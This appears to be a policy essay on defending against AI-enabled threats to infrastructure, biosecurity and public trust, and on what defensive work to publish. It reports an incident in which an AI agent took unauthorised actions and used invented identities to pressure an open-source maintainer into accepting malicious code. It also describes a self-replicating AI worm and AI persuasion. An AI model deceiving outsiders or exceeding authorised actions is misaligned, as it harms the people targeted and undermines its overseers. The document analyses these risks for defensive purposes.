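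AI could greatly reduce the cost of proving software correct, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check each step of a proof. They would still have to write the right specification. For example, a proof that a pump controller always carries out authorised commands doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen the password.

Network separation isolates the computers that run pumps or turbines from office networks and the internet. Some sites use one-way links, which let operators read data from the equipment but physically cannot carry commands back. Separation fails when people carry data across the gap. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, probably reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant on a USB stick.

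Manual fallback lets staff run essential equipment when they can't trust its computers. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. This works only if the equipment still has manual controls and enough people have practised using them, so a utility that automates its last hand-operated valves to save on wages may lose this fallback.

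### Could infrastructure withstand an AI far more capable than people?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that security could hold against an AI smarter than its defenders, because some barriers don't depend on outsmarting the attacker. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, however intelligent the attacker. An AI also can't send commands over a network to a computer that isn't connected to it. It could try to persuade an employee to let it in, but defenders could require several people to approve access.

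Sceptics reply that attackers seldom break the strongest part of a defence. The wolfSSL flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates without breaking the cryptography that protects them. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and employees have given away many passwords. If people can get past these defences, a more capable AI should find more ways to do so.

Requiring several people to agree helps, but less than it first appears. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee and needs three at the same site. If their decisions are independent, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If it tries 1,000 sites, its chance of getting into at least one is:

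1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The decisions may not be independent either, since one convincing fake emergency could persuade all three people at once.

An attacker could choose among power stations, water plants, vehicles and weapons, and hardening all of them could take decades. An AI might also develop a form of attack that nobody has prepared for.

The disagreement is partly about what hardening has to achieve. It probably can't keep a far more capable attacker out of every site indefinitely, but preventing one break-in from disabling a whole country is more plausible if operators use different software at different sites, treat other sites' networks as untrusted, and can run each site by hand. Utilities could start with water treatment and grid control, where a long failure would kill the most people.

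## Defending against AI-assisted biological attacks

Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people, so defenders try to prevent a biological attack, or at least detect it while few people are infected. AI can give an attacker advice and designs, but someone still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. Defenders can intervene at each of these steps. A rogue AI would need people or automated laboratories to carry out the same steps.

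### How much does AI help a novice?

Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most public studies of this have used written tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead had people work in a real laboratory.

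Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). For eight weeks from June 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. The AI models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

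Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Growing cells succeeded for 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group, though chance could explain the gap. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

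The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because far fewer participants completed the tasks than the planners had expected. They had assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to obtain materials or join the steps together.

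These results are mildly reassuring about novices using the AI of 2025. Little can be inferred from them about trained biologists or current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Hands-on skill may also matter less in future. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents could connect design software to automated laboratories, which could let less experienced people turn a design into a physical product.

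### Screening DNA orders and customers

Biologists usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so those companies can refuse dangerous orders. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how companies like his screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

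Companies started screening orders for synthetic DNA after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By 2025, the industry's main consortium had 40 members from 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), but membership is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack points out that a supplier that skips it may win the customer. In June 2026, AI company leaders including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined biosecurity experts in publicly calling for compulsory screening.

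On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
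- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. An institution can lose federal funding over one researcher's violation.

The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into one law that covers every supplier.

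Even that would not cover foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which calls for the US and Chinese governments to discuss screening. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, as the US advocacy group ARI (2026) notes. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers.

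The protection that partial coverage gives depends on what the attacker knows. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that also helped fund the novice trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough "strategic ambiguity" that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

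Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and never miss a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being caught on the first attempt, and the supplier may report the order to the FBI. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them without being caught, and would still be able to if coverage rose to 90%.

Joshua and colleagues say that advances in biology and AI have made some current screening methods inadequate on their own. They support better software and wider checks, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to secure other services an attacker might need, such as contract research and automated laboratories.

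### Can screening catch proteins that AI has redesigned?

Most screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, so it may miss a protein that AI has altered. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began a confidential project with outside partners to find out how serious this problem was. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the results.

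Researchers used open-source AI tools to design more than 75,000 altered versions of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. When they ran the designs through the screening software that DNA suppliers use, it missed thousands of them.

The researchers worked confidentially for 10 months with DNA suppliers and other partners to test the software and write patches. They delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches. GlobalSpec reported that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

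That 97% detection rate covers only the designs most likely to keep their harmful function, not all 75,000. The designs exist only as computer predictions, so it isn't clear how many would work. Some of the 3% that the software missed may be harmless, and an attacker couldn't tell which ones work without making and testing them.

The team that wrote the patches also measured how well they worked, which is the main weakness of the evidence. Under the new US policy, NIST will run its own tests of screening software and suppliers, and these should provide a more independent check. A harder problem is predicting which dangerous proteins people might create in future, which one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called a major challenge.

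The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted to hold back details that could help an attacker. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and gives their identity, affiliation and intended use.
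2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. An approved researcher signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS releases the data or code that the request covers. It sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do.

The scheme provides for releasing material once the danger has passed and for appointing a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

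Confidential repair suited this problem unusually well because a screening patch only has to reach the software's makers and the DNA suppliers that use it, whereas a patch for a cryptography library may have to reach billions of devices. It would be much less useful for a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, because the researchers would have no obvious date to disclose it.

### Spotting an outbreak early

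If an attacker gets past these checks, the next defense is to detect the outbreak while it is small. Doctors usually detect outbreaks when patients fall ill and someone orders the right test. Metagenomic sequencing can find a pathogen that nobody thought to test for, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample. In December 2019, a Chinese laboratory used it on a sample from a patient in Wuhan and found a new coronavirus.

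Public health agencies can sequence samples from patients or from wastewater. Patient samples contain more of the pathogen and show who is infected, but cover only people who seek care. Wastewater covers a whole city, including people without symptoms, but the pathogen's genetic material is heavily diluted.

Early detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If they double every 5 days, detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier avoids four doublings:

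- Doublings avoided: 20 ÷ 5 = 4
- Reduction in infections when the response starts: 2⁴ = 16 times

The response would start at 1,000 infections instead of 16,000. Contact tracers might cope with 1,000 cases but would probably be overwhelmed by 16,000.

More sequencing can provide some of that time. Suppose a wastewater programme can detect a virus once 1 person in 1,000 is infected, and that ten times as much sequencing lets it detect 1 in 10,000. If infections double every five days, the extra sequencing gives about 17 days' more warning. But officials can easily waste those days. If they spend 10 days checking whether the signal is real, infections quadruple in the meantime.

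The US has had a national wastewater surveillance system since 2020, but it mostly looks for known pathogens. The nonprofit SecureBio runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences wastewater without a fixed list of targets, but on a much smaller scale. In December 2024 the UK government announced plans to extend rapid sequencing of severe respiratory infections to as many as 30 hospital sites. The main gap is untargeted sequencing, which is most likely to catch an engineered pathogen but covers few places and doesn't exist in many countries.

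### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators and air cleaning can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, whatever they contain. Reusable rubber respirators can filter more and last for months, so a hospital needs far fewer of them.

The main weakness of respirators is supply. In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held only about 1% of the respirators the country might need in a severe pandemic. Factories can't make up a shortage that large in a few weeks. Respirators also leak if they don't fit, and people have to be willing to wear them.

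Air cleaning protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates many viruses and bacteria. If a room gets the equivalent of two changes of clean air an hour, adding filters that provide another four would reduce the average concentration of airborne virus to a third of its previous level.

The effect on an epidemic could be large. In a simplified example, each infected person infects 2.5 others, and three-quarters of those infections happen in shared rooms that get the extra filters:

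- Infections in those rooms: 2.5 × 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.625
- Infections elsewhere: 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625
- Total: 1.25

If respirators then prevented 30% of the remaining infections, each infected person would infect fewer than 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink even without a vaccine. This estimate is optimistic, because filters help less when people stand close together. Neither measure would stop a disease that spreads through food or insects.

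In 2023 the main US engineering society for ventilation published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but it is voluntary unless an authority adopts it. Most building owners have little reason to pay for protection against a rare attack. IFP, a US think tank, argues that cleaner indoor air also raises productivity and improves students' results, which would give owners a reason to pay even without an attack.

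### Rapid vaccines and treatments

Vaccine designers can now start work as soon as they have a pathogen's genetic sequence. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this time to 100 days by preparing designs, trials and factories in advance.

Even 100 days could be too long if nothing else slows the disease. Starting from 1,000 infections:

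| Infections double every | Doublings in 100 days | Infections on day 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 20 | About 1 billion |
| 10 days | 10 | About 1 million |
| 25 days | 4 | 16,000 |

A real outbreak would slow before reaching a billion people because many would stay at home or become immune. But the table shows why vaccines depend on the earlier defences. Masks and clean air could keep most people uninfected until a vaccine arrived.

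Vaccines also take time to test, manufacture and distribute. Many poor countries waited months longer than rich ones for Covid-19 vaccines, and some people refused them. Political support can disappear too. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Stockpiled treatments avoid some of these delays, but they mostly target known threats. Antibiotics help against anthrax, for example, but few drugs work against many different viruses.

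### Does biology favour the attacker?

Designing a pathogen may be easier than distributing a vaccine. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people. AI could increase the attacker's advantage if it speeds up pathogen design much more than it speeds up clinical trials, vaccine manufacturing and delivery.

The comparison is slightly unfair to defenders, because an attacker who has designed a pathogen on a computer must still make it, and the novice trial suggests that laboratory work is still difficult for beginners. That difficulty offers little protection against a trained team or a state programme.

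Defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen are stronger than pathogen-specific ones such as vaccines. An attacker can redesign a virus to evade an existing vaccine, but a respirator would still filter it. Defenders can also install air cleaning years before an attack, rather than having to develop a countermeasure quickly afterwards. Untargeted sequencing can detect pathogens that nobody specifically looked for, although analysts still have to work out which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous.

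For airborne diseases, the balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends heavily on how much equipment is already in place. Attackers have the advantage today because stockpiles are limited and most buildings lack enough clean air. Governments could change much of this with money and building rules, which is not true of the speed of vaccine trials. More research would help make respirators comfortable and air cleaning cheap, but the larger need is to buy and install equipment that already works.

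### What can be public

Designs for respirators and air cleaners can be public, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from them and manufacturers everywhere need them. Methods for sequencing wastewater can be public too, so that laboratories can compare results. A foreign government is also more likely to believe a warning if its own scientists can repeat the test.

Details of DNA synthesis screening are sensitive, so suppliers usually restrict their full lists of sequences of concern, and researchers share known gaps only with the people who can fix them. Many pathogen genomes are already public, so these restrictions mainly protect information about what the screening software checks and where it fails.

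Some biological data and AI tools fall in between. CEPI plans tiered access to its vaccine-preparedness platform, with tiers based on how easily someone could misuse each part. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends a similar system for AI tools, but adds that access must be fair as well as secure. Otherwise, a committee might approve well-known universities and turn away a capable laboratory in a poorer country that needs the same tool to prepare for an outbreak.

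Researchers can also keep more secret than they need to. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) want suppliers to screen and record every synthesised sequence, which would help investigators trace an attack. But they object to scientists using biosecurity as an excuse to withhold new methods.

Honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified as meeting the rules, but publishing those suppliers' names could reveal which others don't, and so weaken the ambiguity that Joshua and colleagues want to preserve. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict within the country that passed it.

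## Protecting people and institutions from AI manipulation and impersonation

In 2023, Bengio imagined AI "trolls" that would study people online and persuade them one by one. Many trolls together could also pass for a crowd, which would be harder to ignore than a single troll. Researchers have since tested how well AI can argue, and in July 2026 an AI agent invented several people to pressure a real person.

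### How persuasive AI has become

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes.

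The human persuaders had every encouragement. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are relative to a chat about something non-political:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
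| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging platform could impose similar limits, which would remove about 30% of AI's effect if the result carried over. But an operator could still run thousands of slow accounts at once.

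The total number of factual claims, true or false, predicted how much opinions changed better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This makes lasting changes of opinion less worrying, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has tested. It is much less reassuring about fraud, because the victim only has to stay convinced until the money has gone.

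The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a troll's target can stop replying. The experiments covered only half of Bengio's example, because the AI models relied on information about the topic and the study didn't test what they could do with a person's online history.

### The agent that invented its own supporters

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which AI agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

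In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It then used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

AISI had allowed the agents onto the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Most of the actions came from one sustained episode, and AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that the people were real. The incident shows that an AI agent can start deceiving outsiders without being told to, but for these reasons it gives little idea of how often this would happen elsewhere.

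The maintainer could refuse without identifying the supporters, because the code was dangerous no matter who recommended it. But many other decisions depend on who is speaking, such as whether to believe a video of a minister announcing a bank closure.

### Signed records and watermarks

A signed record shows where a photo or video came from. The main public standard, C2PA, works roughly as follows:

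1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the file and records how it made or changed the file.
2. It signs the record with a secret key.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the file since.

A missing provenance record doesn't show that a file is fake, because most genuine files don't have one and many platforms strip records out. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. A valid record can also mislead, since a camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates in 2025 after a user found a way to make a camera sign an image it hadn't taken. Signed records are therefore more useful to a newsroom that wants to prove its footage is genuine than to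 someone trying to expose a forgery.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI developer adds to its model's output. In one method for text, software secretly labels half of all possible words "green" at each step and nudges the model towards them. Human writing should be about half green. If watermarked text is 75% green, the length of the text decides whether anyone can recognise it:

- 200 words: 150 are green. Fewer than one in a billion human texts would have that many.
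- 20 words: 15 are green. About one in 50 human texts would have that many.

A detector could confidently identify a watermarked essay, but the same detection threshold would wrongly flag about 20,000 of a million short posts written by humans. Rewriting the text with another model weakens the watermark, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

Even perfect labelling might not make AI-generated content less persuasive. In his testimony, Bengio wanted such content identified partly to reduce its influence on people's opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no such reduction from labelling messages as AI-generated. Labels should help more when the lie is about who is speaking, as in the minister's video.

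### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Bengio proposes tying social media and email accounts to people who register in person with an ID, which would make it harder for an AI system to take over many accounts quickly. Automated accounts are already common. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus cites a 2025 estimate that they produced about a fifth of the conversation around major events.

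However, whoever holds the register could connect people's posts to their legal names. Dissidents and whistleblowers might stop posting even if nobody ever used the register to identify them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 850 million people have no official ID.

South Korea tried something similar in 2007, when it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The share of abusive comments fell by only about one percentage point in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users from one company, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. The law was meant to stop abuse by people, so its record is weak evidence of how well registration would limit AI accounts, but the privacy risk would be much the same.

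Adler and colleagues propose a way to limit accounts without collecting names. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. They don't favour one design, but a typical one would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The applicant's phone stores the credential and a secret number.
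3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to make a pseudonym. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the evidence, to show that it holds a valid credential.
4. The site checks how many accounts that pseudonym already has. The person gets the same pseudonym each time they join that site but a different one everywhere else, so the issuer and the sites can't link them even if they pool their records.

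Suppose five issuers each give a person one credential, and a site allows three accounts per credential. One person could then open at most 15 accounts. Someone who wanted 10,000 troll accounts would need 3,334 credentials, which would cost about $133,000 if people rented theirs out for $40 each. That would deter a small fraudster but not a government. The site could suspend credentials linked to abuse, forcing the operator to keep renting new ones.

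Real people can also hand their accounts to an AI system, and a credential doesn't show whether its holder is who they claim to be. Issuers would gain power, which a hostile government could use to refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues proposed the credentials but didn't test them, so their effect on fake accounts is unknown.

Bengio's version gives the police a name, which helps if a criminal uses an account registered to himself, but not if the account is stolen or a rogue AI is acting alone. His stated purpose was to limit how many accounts an AI system can control, and anonymous credentials could achieve most of that with less loss of privacy.

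Persuading people to sign up is harder. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives them a digital proof that they are human. It claims 18 million verified users, about 0.2% of the world's population, and has faced bans or regulatory action in seven jurisdictions, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. The company behind it has since announced layoffs and plans to scale back in most of its markets. A social network that accepted only World's credential would shut out almost everyone, so sites would need to accept several kinds of credential.

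### Identifiers for AI agents

A website can use an agent identifier to learn which AI agent it is dealing with, or who is responsible for it. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to personhood credentials. A site could then suspend an agent's owner for the agent's misconduct without learning the owner's name. In March 2026, World released a tool for connecting agents to verified people, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. For a contract or a large payment, the other party would also need to know exactly whom the agent represents.

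A hostile agent can omit its identifier or pretend to be human, as the Mythos 5 agent did. Identifiers therefore restrain hostile agents only on sites that give unidentified visitors less access, a restriction that also penalises people who want to stay anonymous.

Identifiers would be more useful in accidents. If AISI's agents had carried an identifier they couldn't remove, GitHub, which hosted the project, could have traced the activity to AISI immediately. Incident reports would then reach the right people sooner.

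### Checking the request

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues but were all fakes. The employee made the transfers they asked for, and Arup lost about $25.6 million, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

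A call-back rule could have stopped the fraud. Before making a large payment, an employee ends the conversation and phones the person who asked for it, using a number already on file. The employee doesn't have to recognise a fake voice or face. The rule fails if the fraudster has already changed the number on file, so changes to contact details need the same check.

A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve a payment. That employee should verify the request on a separate call, because a second Arup employee on the fraudulent video call would have seen the same convincing deepfakes of colleagues.

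There seem to be no controlled trials of call-backs against AI impersonation, but the rule is cheap enough to justify without that evidence. If a company makes 1,000 large payments a year and each check takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, the checks would cost $10,000 a year. They would pay for themselves by preventing one fraud the size of Arup's every 2,500 years.

Urgent orders are harder to verify. A grid operator told to cut power to prevent an explosion may not have ten minutes to check the order. A code word agreed in advance is quicker to check, but it can leak and people forget it. For orders that could kill people, organisations could keep a dedicated line that staff test regularly, and decide beforehand what to do if nobody answers.

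### What public education can do

In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues published an experiment in which people read Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans about 26% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. Well-educated Indians improved by about 18%, but people in a rural part of India did not measurably improve. In a 2022 study, short videos shown as YouTube ads improved viewers' recognition of manipulative techniques by about 5%.

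Both studies predate today's AI models, and a false headline is easier to question than an opponent who answers every objection. Advice about visual flaws, such as counting the fingers in a picture, goes out of date as image generators improve. Teaching people to call their bank back on the number printed on their card should last longer. It also doesn't encourage general distrust, which would help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

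### Why most of this work has to be public

Most defences against impersonation would stop working if they were secret, although Bengio wanted to keep many defensive methods confidential. Camera makers, websites and browsers all need the same standard to create and check a signed record. Users also have good reason to reject a personhood credential if outsiders can't confirm that it protects their privacy. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) reports that World has released some of its code for these proofs. A call-back rule can also be public, because it works even when the fraudster knows about it.

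The keys that sign records must stay secret. Watermark detectors need some protection too, because a forger with unlimited use of one could keep editing a text until it passed.

Detectors of coordinated accounts lose the most from publication because, as with alarm thresholds, attackers who know the rule can adjust to avoid it. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* calls for platforms to constantly run detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike, for example by posting the same link at almost the same time. If a platform announced that it flagged accounts posting within 60 seconds of one another, an operator could space the posts 61 seconds apart. AI makes this easier because it can give each account its own writing style and change an account's behaviour when others disappear.

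No published test seems to measure how quickly a detector loses its value once attackers know how it works. A secret detector can also lead a platform to silence a real protest movement whose members happen to post together. Platforms could publish how many accounts they remove and how many they later restore, while letting vetted researchers examine the detector's signals and thresholds.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly shared only part of their material. They published their analysis code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They kept the remaining transcripts private under AISI's policy, partly because a record of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

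## Deciding what to publish, share or classify

Most defences, like those against impersonation, have some parts that defenders need to see and others that would help attackers. So the decision to publish is usually about a single part, such as a method, a program, a list of weaknesses or an alarm threshold.

### The case for confidentiality

Bengio wanted confidentiality so that attackers couldn't design around new defences or use the laboratories' advances in capability to build rogue AIs. One attacker he had in mind was a rogue AI, which could read everything on the internet.

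A published defence may also enter the training data of later AI models, which could then use the information without looking it up. Bengio told the Senate that ChatGPT had been trained on a substantial fraction of the internet's text in a few months. Developers could filter papers about defences out of the training data, but this does little against an AI system that can search the web. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental AI program that copied itself from machine to machine. The program could read public security notices, which let it exploit three software flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

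Keeping a defence off the internet blocks both routes. Secrecy about capability is harder to sustain, because companies and universities would keep publishing their own advances. If the laboratories' lead were similar to that of closed models over open-weight ones, secrecy would protect it for between a few months and a year.

### The case for openness

Developers usually test a defence against the attacks they have thought of, and outsiders think of others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) draws on the legal scholar Peter Swire's work to compare landmines with software. A defensive AI is closer to software. Armies hide the location of their landmines because they have little to learn from outsiders, whereas software makers have much more to learn and can't keep flaws secret for long anyway.

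Openness also helps a defence spread, because people can only install tools they know about, and it lets the public check what a programme is doing. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that outsiders need some view of a laboratory's projects to hold it accountable for safety and ethics. Public oversight matters more for countermeasures than for most research because some countermeasures are weapons, such as an AI that breaks into computers to delete another AI.

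Finally, a defence can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. A terrorist who expects DNA suppliers to check orders may not place one. Even a rogue AI might avoid an attack that it expects to fail. Suppliers can deter attackers by announcing that they screen orders, without explaining how.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a broader case for building defences in the open. He wants society to speed up technologies that favour defenders, an approach he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He set out his views in an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). According to Unchained, he endorses security-focused open-source development over closed, proprietary companies. He cites Switzerland, where mountains made it hard for neighbouring communities to attack one another, which helped local self-government survive.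 Good defensive technology could have a similar effect by making people less dependent on a central protector.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) lists progress that includes open-source vaccines, healthier indoor air and Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. ForkLog's *Ethereum Co-Founder Advocates for Open Systems in Healthcare and Finance* reports that he also wants open, verifiable systems in government. These examples suit his argument for openness because an attacker gains little from knowing how an air filter works. They are weak evidence that developers should publish detectors or details of unpatched flaws.

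His concern about central power does apply to Bengio's proposal. Bengio shares it, which is partly why he wants several independent laboratories. But if those laboratories held the most capable defensive AI and published little about it, the public would have to trust that they were behaving well.

### When publication helps defenders more

Whether publication improves security depends on who can use the information and how quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest weighing these questions:

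- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another?
- Do attackers have the skill and equipment to use it?
- Could attackers turn knowledge of a defence into a better attack?
- Would defenders have found out anyway?
- How many more people would work on a solution?
- Does a good solution exist, and how hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Judged by these questions, software flaws are often worth publishing, because attackers may find them anyway and a patch can reach many users automatically. The case for publishing flaws in locks is weaker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of the building's locks. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, so owners would have had to change locks in buildings all over the world. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because knowing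 how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

Attackers benefit most from a paper if they are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code as well extends the zone to less skilled attackers, and publishing a trained model extends it to those who can't afford to train one. AI has probably widened the zone since 2020, because an attacker can now ask a model to turn a written description into a program.

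Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If every team publishes because it expects the others to, nobody's caution has any effect.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. One reason is that AI attacks often exploit social habits that no software update can change, such as recognising a colleague by voice. Detectors also help less than they seem to, because an attacker with a free copy could use it to filter out the fake articles it recognises. Researchers who built a fake-news generator called Grover did this with their own detector, and the remaining articles were harder for it to detect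 until they trained it on many more examples.

This analysis is strongest for research that an attacker can use directly. For a defence, the choice depends mainly on how much weaker it becomes when attackers know about it and how many more people it protects when it is shared more widely.

### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose attacks fall evenly on all targets. Then:

protection = share of targets covered × share of attacks stopped

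In this made-up example, a secret defence is strong but few people have it, while a published one is weaker but common:

- Secret: 20% × 90% = 18%
- Published: 80% × 50% = 40%

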